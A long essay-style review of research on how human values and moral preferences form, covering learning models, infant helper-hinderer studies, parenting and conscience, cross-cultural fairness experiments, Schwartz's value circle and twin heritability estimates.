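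In 2013, Cushman and the psychologist Molly Crockett each proposed an explanation, based on two kinds of learning, for why people can be upset by an action they know to be harmless. In model-based learning, a person learns what leads to what, then evaluates an action by working out its likely results and how good they are. Model-free learning stores only a value for the action itself, based on how it turned out before, and keeps no record of the reasons. The basic prediction-error rule is model-free.

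Suppose a participant thinks that firing the gun will certainly hurt no one and will please the experimenter, which she values at 1. Her model-based estimate is

1 × 1 + 0 × (harm to the experimenter) = 1

But the stored value of shooting at someone's face is −5. If she gives both estimates equal weight, the total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × (−5) = −2, and she hesitates. Telling her again that the gun is fake won't help, because the first estimate already includes that fact and the second can't include it.

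Cushman and Crockett think that many moral aversions are stored values of this kind. This would also explain the trolley cases without Mikhail's moral grammar. Pushing a man off a footbridge resembles the shoving that people learned not to do as children, whereas pulling a switch doesn't resemble anything they learned to avoid. Working out the consequences favours saving five people in both cases, but only in the footbridge case do people have a strong stored aversion to the act that would save them.

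The trouble is that almost none of the participants can ever have shot anybody, so it is unclear where the −5 came from. It could have spread from similar actions, such as hitting people or pointing sticks at them, for which parents scold children. It could also have come from imagination. Priestley and Akam (2026), in *Dopamine ramps as a normative consequence of dual-process control*, propose that model-based forecasts help train the model-free system. In their theory, the forecast counts towards the outcome that the brain learns from, but not towards the stored prediction it corrects:

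error = reward + γ × (forecast for what comes next) − (stored value)

A girl who imagines shooting someone might value what would follow at −10. With a discount factor (γ) of 0.9 and a stored value of 0, the error is −9. At a learning rate of 0.1, the stored value falls to −0.9, although she has never touched a gun. Priestley and Akam developed the theory to explain why dopamine rises as animals approach a reward, and nobody has tested whether moral aversions form this way. If they do, the main objection to Cushman's account would no longer hold, and people could acquire aversions from stories and conversations.

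The aversion might instead be inborn. Crockett's account includes inborn automatic reactions alongside the two kinds of learning, and the experiment doesn't separate these reactions from learned ones. One could compare adults who often fired toy guns at their siblings as children with adults who were never allowed to. If the aversion to shooting is a stored value, the first group should feel it less, because their shooting usually led to laughter. The comparison would need to account for the other ways in which parents who forbid toy guns probably differ from those who don't.

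A 2020 experiment by Patricia Lockwood, Crockett and their colleagues tests the general proposal more directly. Participants learned which choices prevented painful electric shocks to themselves or to a stranger. They relied more on model-free learning when protecting the stranger. This supports the idea that aversions to harming others are often model-free, and suggests that people use the same two kinds of learning for other people's pain as for their own, but in different proportions.

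### Acquiring a liking in the laboratory

The simplest way to change how much someone likes a thing is to pair it with something they already like or dislike. In a typical experiment, people see one unfamiliar face several times next to a picture of a puppy and another next to a picture of a wound, then later rate both faces. Psychologists call the resulting change in liking evaluative conditioning. Wilhelm Hofmann and his colleagues combined 214 studies of it in 2010 and found an average effect of 0.52 standard deviations. If ratings follow a bell curve, an effect of this size would put about 70% of the ratings for favourably paired faces above the average for the comparison faces.

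This is a moderate effect for such a small intervention. It was larger when people had noticed which pictures went together, which makes it look less like automatic association. Tal Moran and her colleagues later used 1,478 participants to repeat a well-known experiment that had seemed to produce conditioning without awareness. They found a small effect when they excluded aware participants by the original criterion, but none when they used three other criteria. So people may be drawing a conclusion about the face, perhaps that the experimenter means it to be seen as nice. The effect also weakened after people saw the faces alone, whereas a real friendship doesn't depend on getting a reward at every meeting.

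Choosing something can also make people like it more. In 1956, Jack Brehm asked women to rate household appliances and then let them choose one of two to keep. Afterwards, they rated the chosen appliance higher than before and the rejected one lower. For decades psychologists took this as proof that choices change preferences, but in 2010 Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out a flaw. Suppose a woman rates a toaster and a lamp at 5 each, but accurate ratings would be 6 for the toaster and 4 for the lamp. She will probably choose the toaster. If her second ratings are accurate, she will appear to have changed her mind when she hasn't.

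Researchers can correct for this by comparing the change in ratings with that of people who rate the items twice *before* choosing. In 2021, Hadar Enisman and her colleagues combined 43 experiments with such corrections and still found an effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. Choice therefore seems to change preferences, though less than the early experiments suggested.

These changes can last. Tali Sharot and her colleagues had people choose between holiday destinations, then rate the destinations again two and a half to three years later. The choice still affected their ratings, but only if they had made it themselves. This is the best evidence here that a brief laboratory event can produce something like a lasting value. It also means that small, arbitrary choices could reinforce themselves. A girl who picks the violin over the flute for no good reason may come to prefer it partly because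 she picked it.

### Goals that act as rewards

People also work for things that no inborn circuit could recognise, such as finishing a crossword. In 2022, Samuel McDougle, Anne Collins and their colleagues tested whether an arbitrary goal can take the place of a reward. On each trial, they showed participants two new abstract images and told them which one was the goal. Participants then made a choice and saw one of the images. Over many trials, participants had to learn which choices tended to produce the goal image.

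The images were meaningless and changed every time, so earlier rewards could not have made any of them attractive. Participants still learned, and brain scans showed reward-like signals in regions connected with dopamine, similar to those seen when people earned points. Activity in the prefrontal cortex suggested that it helped make the images temporarily important.

This makes it much easier to see how a few innate drives could lead to a great variety of adult wants. Once someone adopts a goal, progress towards it can train further habits and likings, whether or not it involves any of those drives. This also gives some support to the cultural view, since people adopt many of their goals from others. But the participants presumably wanted to do well in the experiment, and the images may have mattered to them because of that. The experiment doesn't explain why anyone adopts a goal, and a goal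 that lasts a few seconds is hardly a value. It also wasn't designed to test whether pursuing a goal for long enough makes people want it for its own sake.

### Learning from how moral decisions turn out

Maximilian Maier, Vanessa Cheung and Falk Lieder looked for changes in people's moral decisions. In four experiments with a total of 2,328 participants, each person faced 13 realistic dilemmas between an option that followed a moral rule and one that had better expected consequences. Participants were told the outcome of each decision. Some usually saw good outcomes when they followed the rule, and others when they weighed costs and benefits.

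Participants shifted towards whichever approach had worked. Many carried the lesson over to new dilemmas, so they seemed to have learned about the approach in general rather than about particular actions. What they learned also affected their donations of real money and the moral convictions they expressed afterwards.

This is more impressive than a change in how much someone likes a face, because it extended to costly choices outside the original task. It also doesn't seem to require a special moral learning rule, since people could learn in the same way whether to trust a map or their sense of direction. But the participants could learn from the outcomes only because they already cared what happened. Someone indifferent to the people in the dilemmas would have had no reason to consider one outcome better than another. So the experiments show that experience can change how people pursue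 their moral goals and how much they trust rules, but not where concern for other people comes from.

### How far the laboratory reaches

None of these experiments gave anyone a value as strong as love for a sister. Most measured a rating soon after the event, and the things people came to like were usually new to them, so they had no old attachment to overcome. Small effects may add up over a childhood, but one can't estimate the total by multiplying half a standard deviation by the number of pleasant experiences. Burke's mice learned no more from ten times as many rewards in the same period, and people may also stop changing once they have learned what there is to learn.

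Laboratory studies have probably identified real components of value formation, but it is unclear whether these are enough to explain it. Researchers would get better evidence by randomly assigning people to an activity, such as joining a choir or caring for a dog, and following them for years to see whether they would give up time or money for it after the programme ended.

The experiments also give little sign of a learning mechanism reserved for morality, though hardly any were designed to detect one. Research on taste is a good model for such a test. In 1966, John Garcia and Robert Koelling let rats drink flavoured water while a light flashed and a noise sounded. Rats that then became ill learned to avoid the flavour, while rats that got an electric shock learned to avoid the light and noise. A stronger punishment or a more noticeable flavour can't explain this, because the cue the rats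 learned to avoid depended on the type of punishment.

In a moral version, each action could involve a way of treating another person and a button of a particular colour, with both features predicting the outcome equally well. The outcome would be a stranger's pain for half the participants and a loss of their own money for the rest. If people have a special moral learning mechanism, those who saw the stranger suffer should blame the treatment, and those who lost money should blame the colour. Learning faster about the stranger's pain wouldn't be enough to show such a mechanism, because people might just find the pain more upsetting than losing money. Adults also know from experience that mistreating people hurts them, so they could show the whole pattern without any inborn mechanism. Ruling that out would require very young participants or a treatment whose effects participants had never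 had a chance to learn.

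## Evidence from infants and children

The younger a child is when she shows a preference, the less time she has had to learn it. A newborn has been awake for perhaps forty hours by her fifth day, while a six-month-old has been awake for well over a thousand, many of them with people who feed her and smile at her. A social preference at five days would therefore be better evidence of inborn structure than the same preference at six months.

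Age alone can't show whether a trait is inborn. Animals can learn very early: a gosling learns whom to follow within hours of hatching, and human foetuses learn sounds and tastes in the womb. Inborn traits can also appear late, as beards do. A stricter test is to control everything an animal has seen. Geraci, Surian and colleagues (2025), in *Human newborns spontaneously attend to prosocial interactions*, cite an experiment of this kind with female chicks. The chicks had never seen anything relevant, but they still preferred to approach moving chicken figures that faced each other over figures that stood back to back. Researchers can't raise babies this way, so they test them as young as possible.

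An inborn preference also doesn't have to be complex. A rule that draws the eyes towards things that move together might take a few lines of Byrnes's pseudocode, while a concept of helping might take a great many. So it matters what babies respond to, as well as how early they respond.

### Helpers and hinderers

In 2007, the psychologists Kiley Hamlin, Karen Wynn and Paul Bloom showed babies a wooden shape with large eyes that tried to climb a hill and slid back. Sometimes a second shape pushed the climber up, and sometimes a third pushed it down. An experimenter then held out the helper and the hinderer to see which one the baby would reach for. Fourteen of the 16 ten-month-olds and all 12 six-month-olds chose the helper. When the shape on the hill was an inanimate object, babies had no preference between the one that pushed it up and the one that pushed it down.

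Many people took this as evidence that morality has an inborn core. But in 2012, Damian Scarf and his colleagues pointed out that the climber had bounced when it reached the top, and that babies might simply like bouncing. When they made the climber bounce at the bottom instead, after the hinderer pushed it down, babies tended to choose the hinderer. Hamlin replied that the climber's eyes in Scarf's version didn't stay fixed on the top of the hill, so babies may not have understood what it wanted.

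Several other groups tried to repeat the main finding and failed, including Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?* To get a firmer answer, 37 laboratories on five continents ran the hill experiment through the ManyBabies network, with methods and analyses fixed in advance, and Hamlin took part. Lucca, Yuen and colleagues (2025), in *Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers*, report that the laboratories tested 1,018 babies aged five and a half to ten and a half months and included 567 in the analysis. The helper was chosen by 49.34% of those who saw a climber, while 55.85% of those who saw an inanimate object chose the character that pushed it up. Neither figure differed reliably from chance.

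These percentages represent 187 of 379 babies and 105 of 188. Given the margin of error for 379 babies, the true share that would choose the helper in this experiment is probably between 44% and 54%. In 2007, 26 of 28 babies (93%) chose the helper. The new result is hard to reconcile with even a modest preference of 60%.

The paper originally contained one finding that a defender of the 2007 result might have cited. Babies who habituated, meaning their attention dropped enough to suggest they had taken the events in, seemed more likely than the others to choose the helper or the upward pusher. But Lucca and colleagues' *Correction to “Infants’ Social Evaluation of Helpers and Hinderers”* (2025) explains that this effect came only from the babies who saw an inanimate object, with no general effect across the two groups. The correction did not change the paper's conclusions.

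### Five-day-old babies

Geraci, Hamlin and colleagues tested newborns in a hospital in Catania. Each baby sat on a parent's lap in front of a screen showing two looping cartoons side by side, both of plain grey balls. In the first experiment, one ball approached another in one cartoon and backed away from it in the other. In the second, one ball pushed a struggling ball up a simplified hill or pushed it down. In control versions, the ball being acted on never moved by itself, so adults watching them hardly ever described them in social terms. The third experiment repeated the helping and hindering cartoons with new babies.

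| What the newborns watched | Time spent looking at approach or helping | Time spent looking at avoidance or hindering | Babies who looked longer at approach or helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approach and avoidance, both balls active | 44.5 s | 25.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| The same, one ball inert | 30.6 s | 30.8 s | 8 of 18 |
| Helping and hindering, both balls active | 45.6 s | 30.1 s | 14 of 18 |
| The same, one ball inert | 31.6 s | 37.5 s | 6 of 18 |
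| Helping and hindering, repeated | 45.2 s | 28.2 s | 14 of 18 |

The groups were tiny, but the differences were large, and the researchers had registered their plan for the repeat experiment beforehand. Altogether, 42 of the 54 babies who watched two active balls looked longer at the friendlier cartoon. This would happen by chance less than once in a thousand tries, so the babies were probably responding to something real in the cartoons. They are very unlikely to have seen anyone helped up a hill, so they probably hadn't learned to respond this way.

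It is less clear that the babies were responding to helping. In the helping cartoon, the first ball tries to go up and the second pushes it up, so both move in the same direction. In the hindering cartoon, the second ball pushes the first the opposite way. A baby who likes watching things move in the same direction would prefer the helping cartoon, even with no idea of help. The control versions can't rule this out, because an inert ball has no direction of its own to match or oppose. Geraci and colleagues accept that the preference may be social rather than moral, and suggest that the visual system might pick out such interactions.

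They had planned to repeat the control version too, but the lead researcher moved to another university and lost access to newborns. Repeating it would have been useful because the original control result was a little odd. In the first of their two viewings, babies looked longer at the inert ball being pushed down (22.8 seconds versus 12.9). The direction of movement may therefore affect what newborns look at even without any social interaction.

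A study of older babies makes a visual explanation more plausible. Mello, Serraille and colleagues (2026), in *Neural selectivity for social interactions in the infant brain*, measured brain activity in six- and ten-month-old babies. Regions at the back and side of the brain responded more to two people who faced and moved towards each other than to two who moved apart. These regions were separate from those that responded to body movement in general. By six months, babies have some specialised processing for interactions, but this processing could work without babies judging who is behaving well.

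### Consistent and inconsistent puppets

In *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers*, Woo, Tsang and Hamlin (2026) tested older babies at home over video calls. A toy bear played with a ball and dropped it. One rabbit gave the ball back, and the other ran off with it. Then both rabbits appeared on screen for thirty seconds while a voice asked, "Who do you like?"

In the first experiment, each rabbit behaved consistently. In the other two, one rabbit was consistent, and the other did the opposite on four occasions out of five. The exception came last in the second experiment and first in the third.

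| Experiment | Babies | Average time looking at the more helpful rabbit | Average time looking at the other rabbit | Babies who looked longer at the more helpful rabbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both rabbits consistent | 24 | 10.1 s | 6.6 s | 22 |
| Exception last | 48 | 12.0 s | 9.6 s | 27 |
| Exception first | 69 | 8.8 s | 8.0 s | 35 |

The first result is about as strong as the one from 2007. The second is mixed, because the difference in seconds was statistically significant but the differences in the share of time and the number of babies were not. The babies also didn't look reliably longer when the inconsistent rabbit changed its behaviour, so they may not have noticed the change. The third experiment found no effect.

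This limits how useful the ability could be to a child. Everyone she knows is sometimes helpful and sometimes not, so a baby whose preference disappears after one exception in five couldn't use it to sort the people around her. The difficulty seems to last beyond infancy. In a study that Woo and colleagues cite, four-year-olds preferred actors who were always nice to actors who were always nasty, but did not distinguish either kind from actors who were sometimes nice and sometimes nasty. Only older children reliably made those distinctions.

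### Can both results be right?

Woo and colleagues offer three reasons why they found a preference and ManyBabies didn't. Earlier studies had found larger effects with the lost ball than with the hill. Looking may be a more sensitive measure than reaching, since a baby reaches only once and may be shy of the stranger holding the puppets. And the ManyBabies tests took place soon after the pandemic lockdowns, when babies had met few strangers. According to the notes to *Episode 32* of the podcast It's Innate, Hamlin has recently struggled to repeat classic findings in her laboratory but not online, which fits with the last reason.

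The first reason can't be the whole explanation, because the newborns in Catania watched a hill scene. The second fits the newborns' result but doesn't explain the 2007 result, in which the babies reached, nearly all of them for the helper. The third is possible, and researchers could test it by repeating the hill experiment with babies born more recently.

Sceptics explain the early findings more simply, as flukes that small studies produced and journals published because they looked interesting. Lucca and colleagues conclude more cautiously that the preference in the hill experiment is weaker than earlier estimates, absent, or later to develop. Later development would be hard to reconcile with a preference at five days, so sceptics would have a stronger case if they argued that the newborns were responding to agreement in movement, which need not develop into a liking for helpers.

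Defenders can point to the wider literature. *Infants' Social Evaluations Revisited* (Margoni and Tan, 2026) combined 181 results from published and unpublished studies, and Woo and colleagues regard the overall preference for prosocial characters as robust even with the failures included. This gives the defenders some support, because the results cover many scenarios besides the hill. But an average over many small studies includes any bias they share, and the largest study with a fixed plan found no such preference. The sensible next step would be for many laboratories to show the lost-ball scene and measure both looking and reaching in the same babies. Until someone does this, the original hill result shouldn't carry much weight in an argument for inborn morality.

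Even if babies do prefer helpers, that preference doesn't show what they think a helper is. In *Infants use helping to infer the existence and strength of caring relationships*, Pepe, Woo and colleagues (2026) showed 14- and 15-month-olds one character that helped a second up a hill and another that hindered it. Later, a wall blocked the second character's way, and either the earlier helper or the earlier hinderer moved it. Babies looked longer when the hinderer moved the wall (20.9 seconds against 17.2), as if this surprised them. When the wall blocked a new character instead, they looked equally long whether the helper or the hinderer moved it.

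The babies seemed to expect the helper to keep helping its friend, but had no particular expectation about how it would treat anyone else. Pepe and colleagues conclude that babies read help as a sign of a relationship rather than of good character. If that is right, the early ability is mostly one of recognizing who cares for whom, which a child would need both to have friends and to grow up loyal to a gang.

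A problem with all of this work is that researchers interpret long looks as liking in some experiments and as surprise in others. They have reasons for each interpretation, and the set-ups differ, but a baby can't confirm either one. Children's actions are easier to interpret than babies' looks.

### Early helping

In 2006, Felix Warneken and Michael Tomasello tested 24 children aged eighteen months. An adult dropped a clothes peg while hanging up washing and tried and failed to reach it, or walked into a closed cupboard door with his arms full. Twenty-two of the children helped at least once, usually within seconds and without being asked. They rarely picked up the peg if he had thrown it down on purpose. Three young chimpanzees also helped with out-of-reach objects, but not with the other problems.

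Toddlers can therefore work out what someone is trying to do, and they are often willing to help. By eighteen months, however, most have had plenty of practice, because parents ask small children to fetch and hold things and thank them warmly. Audun Dahl and his colleagues found that encouragement and thanks increased helping among infants of 13 and 14 months but not among slightly older ones, as one would expect if such treatment helps start the habit. Rodolfo Cortes Barragan and Carol Dweck found that toddlers helped an adult more after rolling a ball back and forth with her than after playing beside her. On Byrnes's account, the game might have made her count as a friend.

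Warneken and Tomasello later tested how rewards affect helping. Some twenty-month-olds got a toy each time they helped, some got praise, and others got nothing. When the toys stopped, the children who had received them helped less than those who had received nothing. The researchers took this as a sign that early helping comes from the child's own motivation, which material rewards can undermine.

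The prediction-error rule alone does not seem to explain why the rewarded children later helped less. Suppose helping is worth 0.5 to a child in itself and the toy adds 1. After enough toys, she expects 1.5. When the toys stop, the error is 0.5 − 1.5 = −1, and her expectation falls back towards 0.5. It should never fall below that, so she should help at least as much as children who never received toys. But rats used to a large reward run more slowly for a small one than rats that have only ever had the small one. Disappointment seems to be unpleasant in itself, and it might have put the children off helping too. The experiment is good evidence that toddlers find something about helping rewarding, but it doesn't show whether this is the other person's relief, the thanks they have come to expect or the fun of joining in.

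### Conscience

Grazyna Kochanska has studied how children come to follow rules when nobody is watching. In one of her experiments, a mother tells her child not to touch some attractive toys, then leaves the room. In another, the child plays a game that is impossible to win without cheating. Kochanska distinguishes situational compliance, where a child cooperates only as long as the parent keeps reminding him, from committed compliance, where he takes up the parent's request as if it were his own idea. Children who show more committed compliance tend to follow the rules better when alone.

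Her best-known finding is that how children develop a conscience depends on their temperament. She followed about a hundred children from toddlerhood to age five. Among fearful children, those whose mothers used gentle discipline had a stronger conscience later. Gentle discipline made little difference among fearless children. For them, a warm and cooperative relationship with their mother, or a secure attachment to her, predicted a stronger conscience.

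This makes the effects of upbringing hard to see in averages. Suppose half of all children are fearful and half are fearless, and gentle discipline adds 4 points to the conscience scores of the first half and nothing to those of the second. A study that ignores temperament will find an average effect of 2 points, though no child's score changed by that amount. Sensitivity, the fifth kind of complexity on the list at the beginning, can therefore differ from child to child. But because two routes lead to much the same result, the outcome is more robust for children as a whole.

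The evidence is observational. Mothers may find it easier to be gentle with a child who is easy to manage, and they also pass on their genes. Studies of twins and adopted children can help separate the effects of genes from those of parenting. Still, it would be odd if genes alone produced this pattern, since they would have to link discipline to conscience in fearful children but not in fearless ones.

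### Explaining and punishing

Martin Hoffman proposed that harshness might backfire by frightening the child too much. A child who has hit his brother needs to be upset enough to listen, but if he is too frightened, he will attend to the threat and miss the message. Hoffman thought the best message points out what the act did to someone else ("You've hurt him, look, he's crying"), which he called induction. It makes the child feel sympathy for the victim and connect that feeling to what he has just done. Over time he remembers the idea but forgets who told him, so the guilt he later feels seems to be his own. In a 1967 study of American twelve-year-olds, Hoffman and Herbert Saltzstein found that middle-class children whose parents relied on induction had more developed moral feelings than those whose parents relied on force. The pattern was much weaker in working-class families.

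Alexander raises the problem of which lesson a child draws from being punished for stealing. A parent can settle this with a one-sentence explanation. The parent already knows the lesson and can pass it on, so the child doesn't have to get it from the genome or from a long run of rewards.

In an experiment published in 1965, Jonathan Freedman forbade boys of about seven to ten to play with an expensive toy robot. He threatened some of them with serious anger and gave others only a mild warning. Almost all of them obeyed while he was out of the room. Weeks later, a different adult left them with the same toys and no prohibition. Most of the boys who had received the severe threat played with the robot, compared with about a third of those who had received the mild warning. The usual explanation is that the severe threat was reason enough to obey, so only the boys given the mild warning had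 to find their own reason to avoid the robot.

If children learned only from the size of a threatened punishment, the result should have been the opposite. The result also shows that very little can be enough to produce a change that lasts after supervision ends, although not playing with a robot is a very minor value.

Joan Grusec and Jacqueline Goodnow argued in 1994 that the contrast between explaining and punishing is too simple to account for how children take on their parents' values. They said a child must first perceive the parent's message correctly and then accept it. A calm explanation may fail at the first step because it doesn't sound important, while a raised voice can make clear that the parent is serious. Acceptance depends on whether the child thinks the parent's reaction is fair, which varies with what she did, her age and her temperament. It also depends on whether she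 wants to please the parent and whether she can feel that the value is her own. On this view, no technique works for all children.

### Fairness in different societies

If fairness grew from inborn principles alone, it should develop roughly the same way everywhere. Peter Blake, Katherine McAuliffe and their colleagues tested this in 2015 with 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15 in Canada, India, Mexico, Peru, Senegal, Uganda and the United States. One child in each pair saw a division of sweets between them and could pull one handle to accept it or another to reject it, leaving both with nothing.

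By middle childhood, children in all seven societies had come to reject offers that gave them one sweet and the other child four, though they began doing so at different ages. When an offer gave them four sweets and the other child one, only older children in Canada, the United States and Uganda rejected it more often than they rejected equal offers.

Children more commonly reject an unequal split when it leaves them with less, which is the less admirable reaction. A child who throws away her one sweet so that another child won't get four may object to unfairness, but she may also just hate getting less. Throwing away four sweets because the other child would get only one is harder to explain by envy. It might come from a principle, or from wanting to look fair to the other child and the experimenter. Either way, it seems to need a particular kind of upbringing. This can't simply be a matter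 of growing up in a rich country, since the behaviour appeared in Uganda and not in Mexico.

Bailey House and his colleagues found a similar division in 2013 among children aged 3 to 14 in six societies, including Los Angeles, Fijian villages and Aka foragers in central Africa. Each child could keep two rewards or keep one and give the other to another child. Young children behaved similarly in all six societies, and at first became less generous with age. In middle childhood, their behavior began to diverge between societies and moved towards that of the adults in their own society.

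In 2020, a larger group led by House reported a possible reason for that timing. Across eight societies, what people considered right predicted what adults in their society gave. When the researchers told children that one choice was the right one, older children were more influenced than younger ones. This responsiveness grew in a similar way in each society, and it increased at about the age when the societies diverged.

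Children can know a rule four or five years before they will give anything up to follow it. Three-year-olds already object when a puppet breaks a rule. In a study by Smith, Blake and Harris, children of that age agreed that they should share stickers equally but kept most of them, as they had correctly predicted they would. Children of seven or eight shared the stickers about equally.

The shared timetable could reflect an inborn system for norms that matures in middle childhood, but it could equally reflect self-control, a growing interest in what other children think, or the start of school. The norms children acquire differ from place to place, and the cultural view best explains this variation.

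### How values fit together

By the time they start school, children have many values that can conflict. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed the most widely used map of values, which he defined as broad goals that guide a person's life. He arranged ten of them in a circle: universalism (concern for everyone), benevolence (concern for people close to you), tradition, conformity, security, power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation and self-direction. Neighbouring values are compatible and opposite ones tend to conflict, so someone who values benevolence highly will usually value achievement and power less.

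If the circle were perfect and the ten values were evenly spaced, two numbers would describe all of a person's priorities:

priority of a value = s × cos(angle between that value and the person's favourite)

Here s is how strongly the person favours one side of the circle over the other. If a woman's favourite value is benevolence and her s is 2, benevolence scores 2. Universalism and tradition, each 36 degrees away, score about 1.6, and achievement, on the opposite side, scores −2. Real people's scores fit this pattern less exactly, but researchers have found the circle in more than 500 samples from almost 100 countries.

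Makarova, Döring and colleagues (2025) report in *Research on value development in the school context* that, from about age five, children can distinguish these values if researchers use pictures or animations instead of abstract words. At the start of primary school, their priorities already follow the circle nearly as well as those of adults. Polish children who were seven to ten at the start of one study ranked concern for others highest and power and achievement lowest. Their priorities were moderately stable over two years, but novelty and independence became more important to them, and tradition, conformity and security became less so.

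These priorities are linked to behaviour, and teachers and classmates describe children who give weight to concern for others as more helpful. Values predict later behaviour better than behaviour predicts later values, but the reverse effect also exists, which fits the laboratory finding that people come to like what they have chosen. Some children's priorities become less coherent as they move into adolescence, and those children's values change more in the following years.

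The circle is widespread and appears early. A nativist might take this as a sign of inborn structure, but it may only reflect conflicts that children face everywhere. A boy in Kraków or Haifa can't put all his effort into both beating his classmates and helping them, and any child who tries will find this out. Similar conflicts would produce a similar circle without any gene for it.

Values keep changing in adulthood. In *Human Values Across the Lifespan*, Gvirtz, Montecchi and colleagues (2025) analysed answers from 80,814 people aged 18 to 75 who had taken an online quiz to find out which Star Wars character they resembled. As in earlier research, self-interest and openness to new things increased during adolescence, and concern with security increased during adulthood. The quiz compared people of different ages at one time, so some of the differences may be due to generation rather than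 age. Participants were also mostly young, with an average age of 27.5 and as few as 25 people at some ages. Other studies have found that migration, parenthood and war can also change people's values.

The most useful finding about complexity is that answers to the quiz's two questions for each of the ten values did not always change together with age. One security question is about being organised and the other is about wanting a stable government, and the reliability the researchers report implies that people's answers to the two correlate at only about 0.17. Gvirtz and colleagues found that the twenty separate answers contained more information about a person's age than the ten values did, and that grouping the answers could hide real trends or produce contradictory ones. So the circle is a good summary of how people's values tend to fit together, but fully describing even these twenty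 answers would take many more than two numbers.

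## Evidence from twins, early brain injury and deprived childhoods

The mothers in Kochanska's research gave their children both genes and discipline, so her results can't show how much each mattered. No ethical experiment could separate the two completely, but some situations that arise outside experiments come close. Twins raised in the same home share all their genes if they are identical and about half if they are fraternal. An injury in infancy can damage part of the brain without changing the home. A bad orphanage deprives children of ordinary care, whatever genes they have. In each case one factor in value formation varies much more than the others, and researchers can see which values change with it.

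### The twin method

Identical twins have almost exactly the same DNA. Fraternal twins, like other siblings, share on average half of the DNA that varies between people. If identical twins are more alike than fraternal twins are in how much they value tradition, for example, then genes probably affect that value.

Suppose researchers question a large number of twins, and their answers correlate at 0.45 for identical pairs and 0.25 for fraternal pairs. (At a correlation of 1, one twin's answer would predict the other's perfectly, and at 0 it wouldn't help at all.) Let A be the share of the differences among people that goes with genetic differences. Let C be the share that goes with the shared environment, meaning anything besides genes that makes twins from the same home alike. Then

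identical twins: A + C = 0.45

fraternal twins: ½A + C = 0.25

Subtracting gives ½A = 0.20, so A, the heritability, is 0.40, and C is 0.05. The remaining 0.55 is the non-shared environment, which covers everything that makes identical twins differ. It includes having different friends, chance events in brain development, and measurement errors, such as one twin misreading a question.

Measurement error can make up a lot of that remainder. If 40% of the variation in people's answers is noise, both correlations are only 0.6 times their true values, which would be 0.75 and about 0.42. Those values give a heritability of 0.67, a shared environment of 0.08 and a non-shared environment of 0.25. That leaves less than half as much variation for the twins' separate experiences to explain.

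The method also assumes that people don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If more similar treatment had raised the identical twins' correlation from 0.40 to 0.45, the true heritability would be 2 × (0.40 − 0.25) = 0.30.

Twin studies also assume that parents choose each other at random. *Sources of Differences in Right-Wing Authoritarianism and Social Dominance Orientation* (Kandler, Instinske and Bell, 2025) cites a combined analysis in which partners' political values correlated at 0.58. Parents who are alike tend to pass on similar genes, so their fraternal twins share more than half of the relevant genetic differences. If the share is 55%, heritability in the example becomes 0.20 ÷ 0.45 = 0.44, and the estimated effect of the shared environment falls almost to zero. This error makes genes look less important than they are, the opposite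 of the error about treatment.

Some researchers use correlations among many kinds of relatives instead of twins alone. *Twin heritability models can tell you whatever you want to hear*, a critique of such methods, points out that when parents pass on a trait through culture, the correlations can look exactly as they would if the trait were genetic. To distinguish cultural from genetic transmission, researchers need families separated by adoption or fostering.

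Even a correct heritability figure includes effects that genes have through the environment. A tall boy gets picked for the basketball team, makes friends there and comes to love the game. His genes only made him tall, but twin studies would count much of his love of the game as genetic.

### Personal values, moral judgements and politics

*Beyond culture and the family* (2020) reviewed all the published twin studies of personal values. Across most studies and most values, identical twins were more alike than fraternal twins. The heritabilities that differed reliably from zero ranged from 24.5% to 85.7%, and the shared environment generally mattered less.

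The psychologist Ariel Knafo-Noam has done much of this work with children. The earliest such study, Knafo and Spinath's *Genetic and environmental influences on girls' and boys' gender-typed and gender-neutral values*, questioned 271 pairs of German twins aged 7 to 11. Heritability was between 28% and 55% for the two main dimensions of Schwartz's circle. In *Values in Middle Childhood*, Uzefovsky, Döring and Knafo-Noam (2015) then asked 174 pairs of Israeli seven-year-olds to sort cartoons by the importance of what a child was doing in them, such as helping others.

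| Values of Israeli seven-year-olds | Genes | Shared environment | Non-shared environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concern for others | 29% | 0% | 71% |
| Power and achievement | 47% | 0% | 53% |
| Tradition, conformity and security | 31% | 0% | 69% |
| Novelty and independence | 0% | 19% | 81% |

The last row looks very different from the others, but only 62 of the pairs were identical, so the difference could easily be due to chance. German researchers who compared 399 pairs of twins with their parents attributed the resemblance between parents and children mainly to genes. Children may therefore share their parents' values to some extent without having learned them from their parents.

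Twin studies of moral judgement have been less consistent. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt's moral foundations theory holds that morality rests on at least five inborn concerns, including care, fairness and loyalty. If so, differences between people in these concerns should be heritable, but an early twin study found little sign of this. Haidt objected on his website, The Righteous Mind, that the study's first questionnaire was too poor a measure to test the prediction. His objection is reasonable, because noisy measurements hide heritability, and later studies support him. *Are Moral Intuitions Heritable?* (2020) used moral dilemmas instead and found consistent evidence of heritability. Zakharin and Bates (2022) found that two broad groups of moral concerns were heritable, in two studies with a total of 2,020 participants.

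Timothy Bates later studied Australian twins' attitudes to utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that does the most good overall. *Twin study uncovers heritable roots of moral thinking* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) reports that equal concern for everyone's welfare was 58% heritable and willingness to harm some people for the greater good was 42% heritable, with largely separate genetic influences on the two. Both figures are within the usual range for psychological traits. *Justice sensitivity is undergirded by separate heritable motivations* reports that genes typically account for between 30% and 60% of the differences in such traits and the shared environment for less than 15%.

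Parents seem to have more influence on their children's politics. Kandler and colleagues studied 1,440 German families with twins aged about 15, 21 or 27. They measured authoritarianism, which is roughly a liking for obedience and convention, and social dominance orientation, a liking for some groups ranking above others. They found that parents passed on authoritarianism partly through upbringing, but found no clear sign of this for social dominance. After correcting for measurement error, they attributed 14% of the differences in authoritarianism and 37% of those in social dominance to experiences that family members didn't share.

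Adoptive families give a more direct test, because the parents and children aren't genetically related. *Parent Contributions to the Development of Political Attitudes* reports on 394 adoptive and biological families whose children were over 30. For most of the seven attitudes it covers, parents had influenced their children both through genes and in other ways. Genes had their largest effects on religiousness and social liberalism, while upbringing had its largest effects on general political orientation and egalitarianism. Upbringing can therefore affect at least some values long after a child leaves home.

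### Miller's case against shard theory

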